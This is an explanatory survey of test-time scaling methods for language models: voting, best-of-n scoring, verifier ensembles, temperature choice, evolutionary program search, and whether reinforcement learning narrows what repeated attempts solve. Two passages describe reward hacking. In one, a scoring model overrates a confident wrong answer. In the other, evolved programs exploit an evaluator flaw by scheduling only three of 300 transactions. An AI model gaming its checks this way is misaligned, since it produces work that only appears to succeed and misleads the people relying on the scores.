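The gap was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77 percent of single attempts and 87 percent of votes right, and found a right answer to every problem within 10,000 attempts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 93 percent of single attempts and 97 percent of votes right.

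Extra attempts lower accuracy on some problems, as the paper's title suggests. Overall accuracy on these two sets levelled off, though, because losses on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong roughly balanced late gains on problems where it was right.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single attempt with a vote over 64 attempts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34 to 37 percent. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the chance on 66 percent of the questions and raised the average from 27 to 31 percent.

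Suppose, for example, that a model has success rates of 20, 20 and 45 percent on three questions, and the right answer is its most common answer only on the third. Single attempts average 28 percent. With many votes, the success rates approach 0, 0 and 100 percent, for an average of 33 percent. Voting hurts on the first two questions, but it gains more on the third than it loses on those two.

### Does agreement show which votes to trust?

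Strong agreement among attempts may not reveal when the most common answer is wrong. In Bahuguna's experiment, on the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 53 percent of the time for Qwen and 29 percent for Llama. Llama's most common answer was right less often on those questions than on the ones with little agreement.

The model's own probabilities did not help identify the right answer either. When an attempt by Qwen disagreed with the favourite, the letter it chose was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter. The model writes the letter after its reasoning has settled on an answer, so the probability reflects what the reasoning concluded and hardly indicates whether that conclusion is right.

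These two models are small and do not reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On AIME problems, for example, two wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter version matched 26 percent of the time with reasoning and 14 percent without it. Reasoning therefore makes errors less scattered, which is bad for voting.

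But reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight attempts were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects seem to cancel out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors in single attempts, both for the models that reasoned and for those that did not.

Althoubi also weighted each attempt's vote by its apparent confidence, estimated from signs such as the answer's length or its token probabilities. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test did significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5 percent of the time, and when it differed, it was right in only 56 percent of cases.

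### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n replaces the vote with a scoring model, often called a reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is. The language model makes *n* attempts, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike voting, this can pick a right answer that appeared only once, and it also works for essays and programs.

Choosing the attempt that a scoring model ranks highest can in principle work as well as using a perfect verifier, if the model always ranks a right attempt above the wrong attempts at the same problem. A model that gives high scores to attempts at easy problems and low scores to attempts at hard ones can look accurate over a whole benchmark and still be useless for choosing among attempts at any one problem. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, the scores separated good repairs from bad ones less well within a single issue than across all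 issues.

Best-of-n can also get worse as *n* grows. Suppose a model's attempts fall into these groups:

- 30 percent are right, and the scoring model gives them 7 points.
- 69.5 percent are wrong in ordinary ways and get 4 points.
- 0.5 percent are wrong but have some feature that the scoring model overrates, such as a confident tone, and get 10 points.

The user gets a right answer if at least one attempt is right and none belongs to the overrated group. The probability is 0.995ⁿ − 0.695ⁿ:

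| Attempts | Right answer returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The scoring model is very useful for choosing among ten attempts, because an answer it overrates rarely turns up in so few. In a thousand attempts, an overrated answer almost certainly turns up, and it gets chosen because it has the highest score. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

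Real scoring models don't necessarily fail this way. Iyengar proves that as *n* grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the attempts with the very highest scores. If nearly all of those are right, more attempts keep helping, but if few are, accuracy eventually falls. Brown and colleagues' experiment fell in between, with best-of-*n* accuracy levelling off before 100 attempts.

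Theoretical work supports the warning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis in which a larger *n* can worsen reward hacking when the scoring model is imperfect, but selecting answers more cautiously restores steady gains under certain assumptions. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the average quality of the chosen answer may stop improving as *n* grows if the model seldom produces good answers.

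### Combining many weak verifiers

One scoring model may make mistakes that others don't. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are reward models, and others are ordinary language models that judge whether an answer is correct.

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a pass or a fail, drops the worst verifiers, and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts are right, so the odds that an attempt is right are 2 to 3. A pass from a verifier that passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones triples those odds, which raises the probability to 67 percent. A pass from a verifier that passes 60 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones raises it only to 44 percent.

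Estimating these rates normally takes many questions with known answers. Weaver needs only a few, because it estimates the rates mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make unrelated mistakes, they agree more often than chance only because both can tell right answers from wrong ones. Comparing agreement rates across many pairs therefore shows which verifiers are accurate.

The main test used 100 attempts per question by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

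| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Voting fell almost 20 points short of a perfect verifier, and Weaver reduced that gap to about 4. The plain average did worse than voting, so the weights matter as much as the number of verifiers. To save computing power, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single small model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98 percent of the accuracy.

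In Iyengar's tests, the attempt with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43 percent of the time on GPQA. Using a single language model to judge each attempt gave 46 to 49 percent on GPQA. These figures do not directly contradict the 72 percent in the table, because Iyengar used a larger set of 646 GPQA questions and attempts by an older Llama model. But they suggest that a combined score that works well on one set of questions may not work on another.

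Weaver's method also assumes that the verifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in Iyengar's data they often made the same ones. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and on average about half of the models accepted each answer. At least six of the eight accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with the roughly 14 percent expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one therefore gained nothing on MATH-500. On GPQA, where the judges made the same mistakes less often, it added almost 5 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

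### Overruling the vote

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much better selection could improve on majority voting with newer models. They gave 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests to three open reasoning models, with 16 attempts per problem. The majority vote was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 attempts in only 43 percent of cases, so even a perfect verifier could not have corrected the other 57 percent.

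Ma and Zhang then looked for evidence strong enough to overrule the vote. They collected eight more answers to each problem and replaced the winning answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. Eight more attempts by the same model almost never changed the result, because they usually confirmed the vote or didn't agree with each other.

Having the model write eight programs that compute the answer worked better. Requiring at least six programs to agree corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and made no right ones wrong. Requiring only five corrected 2.8 but made 0.7 right ones wrong. The gain may come from programs doing arithmetic exactly, although a program can still solve the wrong problem.

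Answers from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 wrong votes per 100, but combining the two models' answers never clearly beat using the more accurate model alone. When the original vote was over 16 answers from the weakest of the three models, a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers was more accurate than using those eight to correct the original vote.

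## How should a fixed budget of attempts be spent?

A user with a budget for a hundred attempts can vary them rather than run them all the same way. They can change the temperature, start new attempts partway through an old one, let later attempts build on earlier ones, or make a few long attempts instead of many short ones. They can also move on to another problem. Which option looks best often depends on whether researchers measure the budget in attempts, tokens or dollars.

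### Temperature

For a single problem, the temperature with the highest success rate per attempt is best for any number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises whenever *p* rises. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this point, which shows that more attempts do not by themselves call for more variety.

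Across a whole benchmark, however, the best temperature usually rises with *k*. In the 2021 study of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, it was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Jeong attributes the rise to differences between problems in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026). Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the success rate on the easy ones from 60 to 30 percent and raises it on the hard ones from 25 to 40 percent.

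| Attempts per problem | Best temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| very many | 0.78 |

With one attempt, a higher temperature loses twice as much on the easy problems as it gains on the hard ones. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the easy problems anyway, so the hard ones matter more. Pass@10 rises from 97.2 percent at temperature 0 to 99.0 percent at 0.67.

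The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts increases. In another of Jeong's examples, a higher temperature helps four fifths of the problems and hurts the rest. Temperature 1 is best for a single attempt, but at that temperature the problems it hurts have a success rate of only 10 percent, so the best temperature falls towards 0.42 with more attempts.

A model may also solve different problems at different temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, made 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher across all twelve temperatures than at temperature 0.6 alone, but this took twelve times as many attempts. In a fairer test on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B made 13,312 attempts per problem at a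 single temperature and solved no more problems than it had in the first 1,024, but it solved two more of the 30 problems when a similar number of attempts was spread over many temperatures.

Two problems are weak evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two successes would still both occur at the same temperature half the time.

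Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, collected more data from four open models with at most 20 billion parameters, typically making 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some values of *k*. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit *k*.

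A compromise temperature does well because splitting the budget between temperatures wastes many attempts. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 4 percent at their own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and 3 percent at a temperature in between. If a user splits a hundred attempts at each problem evenly between the two best temperatures, only fifty are useful, and the chance of solving each problem is 87 percent. If all hundred use the compromise temperature, the chance is 95 percent. For small success rates, splitting is better only if the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than half the rate at the best one. Orly and colleagues found that problems of similar difficulty mostly share workable temperatures, so splitting seldom helps much.

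For an open model, it therefore makes sense to tune one temperature for the planned number of attempts. Users of many leading reasoning models can't do this because the providers fix the temperature.

### Branching from one answer

Fresh attempts often spend tokens on similar openings. In Fork-Think with Confidence, the method of Al-Khalili and colleagues, the model first writes up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding. The software finds the token where the model was least certain, and the model writes 32 continuations from just before it. A majority vote picks the answer. The researchers compared this with a vote over 32 fresh attempts:

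| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% fewer tokens, +1.7 points | 27% fewer, +0.2 | 27% fewer, +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 10% fewer, no change | 14% fewer, −0.9 | 25% fewer, −4.8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 8% fewer, −0.8 | 7% fewer, +4.0 | 3% fewer, +2.8 |

Accuracy was mostly similar but clearly fell in one case. Sharing the opening explains only part of the token savings. On AIME 2024, it could have saved Qwen3-8B at most about 2 million tokens, but the model used 6 million fewer, so its continuations must also have been shorter.

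Branching at an uncertain token probably does not matter much. When the researchers branched at the most certain token instead, DeepSeek-8B had the same accuracy on AIME 2024 and used only 5 percent more tokens. A simpler method saved more tokens. The model makes fresh attempts one at a time and stops once the leading answer is very unlikely to lose the vote. With this method, all three models kept their AIME 2024 accuracy while using about half the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, however, early stopping cut Phi-4's accuracy from 67 to 58 percent. All these models are small and open, so the savings may be different for leading models.

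Power sampling also goes back to earlier points in an answer, but it rewrites a single answer instead of collecting votes. It aims to draw each complete answer with a chance proportional to its probability raised to a power, such as the fourth. This favours answers that are likely as a whole, whereas a low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. In the earlier example where greedy decoding picks "cereal" over the more likely "porridge" sentence, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 would start with "cereal" 84 percent of the time, while power sampling with the fourth power would start with "porridge" 51 percent of the time.

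No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so the method works by trial and error:

1. The model writes a block of text, for example 192 tokens.
2. The software picks an earlier position, and the model rewrites the text from there.
3. A statistical rule called Metropolis–Hastings compares the probabilities of the two versions to determine whether the new one replaces the old.
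4. After several rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

The original version picks positions evenly, so it wastes many rewrites on text that hardly changes. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips blocks where the model was nearly certain throughout and starts most rewrites just before uncertain tokens. This version ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and had the best or equal-best accuracy in five of nine combinations of model and test. The paper tested only small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. It measured the speedup against the original sampler and took its accuracy figures for best-of-32 from another paper, so it remains unclear whether power sampling beats ordinary repeated attempts that use the same amount of compute.

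### Which problem gets the next attempt?

A user with many problems could have the model retry each one until an attempt passes the verifier, but then one very hard problem can use up the whole budget. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose a different order, called Reset and Discard. The model attempts every problem once, the user discards the solved ones, and they repeat this with the rest until the budget runs out.

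Suppose a user has a hundred attempts for a hundred problems. Half the problems have a success rate of 50 percent per attempt and half have a rate of 1 percent, but the user doesn't know which are which. One attempt at each solves about 25 problems. Repeating each problem until the model solves it before moving on solves about three, because the model soon gets stuck on a hard one.

A problem with fewer failed attempts is probably easier, so the next attempt is better spent there. Meir and colleagues prove that moving to another problem after every attempt is the best policy when attempts are independent and nobody knows in advance how hard each problem is. The proof also covers imperfect verifiers, as long as they pass right attempts more often than wrong ones.

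With Llama-3.1-8B, one round of Reset and Discard solved 81 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while staying with each problem solved 34 percent with the same number of attempts. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Lite, Reset and Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of problems. These ratios are large partly because staying with a problem indefinitely is a poor policy. The gain would be smaller compared with giving up after five failures, and the method does not help someone who has only one problem.

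Meir and colleagues used open models, not all of them small, and their proof doesn't depend on which model is used. Adamczewski and Bloom followed a similar order with the Erdős conjectures.

### Should attempts learn from earlier ones?

Independent attempts waste partial results, such as the steps that some of Naskręcki's failed runs completed. A system that passes work from one attempt to the next can use these results, but it may also pass on mistakes.

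Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, has three language model parts: one writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it. Checking and revision repeat until the solution passes or the system reaches a limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel, and used the same underlying model for both. Aletheia scored 95 percent on 30 olympiad-level proof problems, more than Deep Think at any amount of computation they tested, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. They could not set Aletheia's computation exactly, so the comparison at equal computation is only approximate.

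Aletheia also often reports that it has no solution. It answered fewer than 60 percent of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82 percent of those answers were right. A mathematician who has to check every answer by hand may prefer fewer, more reliable answers to a full set of doubtful ones.

The checker works better when it doesn't see the reasoning that produced the solution. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong answer seem well supported. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source proof system that separates prover and checker for the same reason. The system also uses several models, because one model's attempts can fail in the same way even when they are independent. Pooling different models helped on FrontierMath too.

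In each round of Bolzano, an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, several provers work in parallel without seeing one another's current work. A checker then decides which ideas, failed approaches and proofs go into a shared record for the next round. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) reports results on eight research problems, six of them publishable.

In a follow-up also called *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran the system on about 3,800 open problems and estimate that it solved 214. They carefully checked only four of these solutions and had the original papers' authors confirm them. They warn that if the checker accepts a false lemma, later provers may repeat it with growing confidence. If the attempts were independent, the same false lemma would spoil only one attempt. The experiment can't show whether the record is worth this risk, because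 it didn't compare the system with using the same models directly. These runs also used only one prover per round, so they did not test parallel provers.

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that a computer can score. A model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the model then edits some of the best programs so far. One task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

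*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether this machinery is necessary by giving three methods $20 each per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four problems. A method that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed some results. AlphaEvolve's published scores, probably from a much larger budget, were better than those of the independent attempts on seven problems.

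Most studies of evolutionary search compare it with independent attempts by letting both generate the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this gives evolution about six times as many tokens. Its prompts contain earlier programs, so each new program takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent attempts on five tasks, using gpt-5-mini and equal numbers of tokens. Evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 cases. It was 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. Repeatedly editing a good solution seems to help on that problem. Evolution's scores were still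 rising when the comparison ended, so a larger budget could widen its lead.

Evolution also spreads tricks that exploit flaws in the evaluator. In a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the winning program scored five times as high as the best independent attempt by scheduling only three transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick. An independent attempt can find the same trick, but the next attempt doesn't start from it. When Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, evolution's advantage fell from a factor of five to 2 percent.

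Hill Sampling keeps much less history. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) have a model write up to 512 edits of the best program so far, keep the best result, and repeat. They used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. With the same number of programs, this method beat independent edits of the original program on circle packing, but showed no significant difference on a problem about sets of numbers. The circle packing result beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.01 percent, a difference that matters mainly for setting records.

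*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for evolution in writing control programs for mobile networks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution kept producing better programs throughout a budget of 64, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. But the budget was measured in programs, so the evolutionary runs may have used more tokens.

### Many short attempts or one long one?

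With a perfect verifier, two half-length attempts are better than one full-length attempt if 1 − (1 − *p*)² is higher than the full-length attempt's success rate, where *p* is the success rate of each half-length attempt. If the full-length attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, each half-length attempt has to succeed more than 16 percent of the time. With four quarter-length attempts, each has to succeed more than 8.5 percent of the time. Shorter attempts are therefore better unless cutting the length sharply lowers their success rate.

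*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares two ways to spend 16,000 tokens on small reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). Parallel attempts were about 22 percent more accurate than a single attempt that the researchers prolonged by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a vote over 64 attempts of 32,000 tokens each was far more accurate than one chain of reasoning with the same total budget.

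*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3-30B on GPQA Diamond. With 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, repeatedly refining one answer beat a vote over parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points. When a budget is that small, each parallel answer may be too short for a graduate-level question. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For Gemma3 models, voting at every step over answers given without reasoning helped slightly, but spending the same number of tokens on reasoning helped much more.

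The results are compatible if an attempt needs a certain length to finish its work and gains little from extra length. In that case, the budget should go first to making each attempt long enough, and then to running more attempts. Parallel attempts are also faster because they can all run at once.

### Spending the money on a stronger model

A user can also buy one attempt from a better model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared these options in dollars, including the cost of choosing an answer. The table shows their results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5.5, with the average cost per problem:

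| Method | Contest mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 76.7%, $0.051 | 99%, $0.013 |
| Flash, three attempts, Flash picks one | 86.7%, $0.176 | 96%, $0.077 |
| Flash, critique and revision | 80.0%, $0.096 | 98%, $0.017 |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 95.0%, $0.103 | 93%, $0.028 |

In mathematics, three attempts with the cheap model cost more than one with Opus and were less accurate. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, about half as high, the three attempts would cost slightly less than the one with Opus. In programming, a single attempt with the cheap model was the cheapest and most accurate option. There were only 60 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance.

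Yang and colleagues also tested office-style tasks in simulated apps, where a model can't undo actions such as sending a message. Flash therefore compared several plans and carried out only one, which raised its success rate from 49 percent to at most 51 percent. Having it review its own work every two steps lowered the rate to 34 percent. Opus completed 92.5 percent of the tasks in one attempt each, at about five times the cost.

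## Does reinforcement learning shrink what repeated attempts can solve?

Developers train most leading models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts at problems. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics with a known result or code with tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight. Training makes the model right more often on a single attempt, but it also makes the attempts more alike. Given hundreds of attempts per problem, the model might therefore solve fewer problems than it would have before training.

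### What a group of attempts can teach

GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It calculates an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

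GRPO therefore needs attempts that differ. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, all eight would be identical and get the same mark. Even with sampling, the model often learns nothing from hard problems. All eight attempts fail 43 percent of the time if the success rate is 10 percent, and 92 percent of the time if it is 1 percent.

### Better at one attempt, worse at hundreds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics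 benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

An example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@256 is almost 100 percent. Training raises the success rate to 50 percent on 90 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other ten. Pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls to 90 percent.

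Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems that were not in its training set:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. A version other researchers had trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but does not teach it new ones. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, improved pass@k at every number of attempts.

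When the researchers raised the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Lucky answers, longer training and a teacher's help

Some of the base models' successes could be luck, because a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. A small DeepSeek model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

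Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20 percent of the time, and half of the attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts earn 0.35 more than average and unsound ones 0.35 less, and training therefore favours sound reasoning. But this argument is about the average attempt, and a model could still lose its rare solutions to particular problems.

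Lucky answers probably don't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base models overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Another objection is that most models in these comparisons had too little training. ProRL's developers, who released a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2025, argued that long training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. Yang later tested that model on 1,060 competition problems in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026). It was 11.4 points ahead of its base model with one attempt but 2.1 points behind with 128. Long training evidently didn't prevent the loss at many attempts in competition mathematics, though the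 model may have gained in other subjects.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to use problems on which every attempt in a group fails. They sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find the ones a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, the model first trained on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then went through ordinary RLVR.

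Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but judging from the totals, they could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved.

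The teacher's examples are a small amount of distillation, so this result doesn't show that RLVR alone teaches new solutions. The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. One of them, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning, has a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024 and a pass@256 of 17 percent. If the test cut off the model's answers or failed to recognise them, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish and format an answer.

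### Is a crossing more than noise?

Researchers on both sides had mostly judged by eye whether the curves crossed. Yang points out that a crossing requires the trained model to be ahead at one number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Separate error bars can't establish that both hold at once, since pass@100 and pass@101 come from the same attempts and have nearly the same errors.

Yang instead took the difference between the two models on each problem and reweighted the problems at random 4,000 times to get an uncertainty band for the whole curve of differences. Yang counted a crossing as statistically supported only if the entire band was above zero at some number of attempts and below zero at a larger one.

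The first test covered nine public RLVR models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion, and the upper edge of its band was less than 0.1 percentage points below zero. Nine independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one. After correction for multiple tests, none of the nine showed a supported crossing.

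Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

The losses could also have been real, because the test often misses small ones. Yang estimated that an experiment of this size would detect ProRL's loss at 16,000 tokens only 21 percent of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts. For DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, the chance of detecting the loss with about a million attempts by the two models together was 88 percent if the attempts covered 4,000 problems and 49 percent if they covered 1,000.

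### How a token limit creates or hides a crossing

Benchmarks normally count an unfinished answer as wrong. Base models often write longer or less disciplined answers than trained ones, so a tight limit tends to hurt them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead with one attempt | Crossing |
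|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | supported |

More than half of DeepScaleR's lead under the 8,000-token limit disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. The 8,000-token limit also hid the later loss.

On programming problems, a very tight token limit had the opposite effect. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model with one attempt, and the results did not support a loss with more attempts. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50 percent of the base model's answers and 61 to 82 percent of theirs, and both did worse than the base model at every number of attempts.

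Cut-off answers matter less for the Qwen models that Yue and colleagues used. Yang found that an 8,000-token limit cut off fewer than 2 percent of these models' answers, both before and after training. The main doubt about their crossings is whether the tests included enough problems.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang gave four trained models 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Each model made 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

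| Model | Difference from base, 1 attempt | Difference from base, 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

*A lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did; a gained problem is the reverse. The numbers of gained problems follow from Yang's other figures.*

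The crossings of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models were statistically supported, and for both, the loss began between about 11 and 63 attempts. Neither larger model showed a statistically supported loss. Some problems in the last two columns switched between solved and unsolved by chance, since a model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem has a 28 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts.

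### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

Yang found that two problems with the same success rate before RLVR can have very different rates after it. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, while ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Researchers often describe RLVR as a rule that turns each old success rate into a new one, raising it on easier problems and lowering it on the hardest, but such a rule would give both problems the same new rate.

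This spread lowers pass@k even if the average success rate stays the same. In Yang's example, a problem with a success rate of 1 percent has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If the rate falls to 0.01 percent, the chance falls to 2.5 percent. If two problems both start at 1 percent, and training lowers one to 0.01 percent and raises the other to 1.99 percent, the average rate is still 1 percent. But the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts becomes 2.5 percent on the first problem and 99.4 percent on the second, so the average chance falls from 92 to 51 percent. Raising the second problem's rate to 50 percent would hardly change that average, because the model already almost always solves that problem within 256 attempts.

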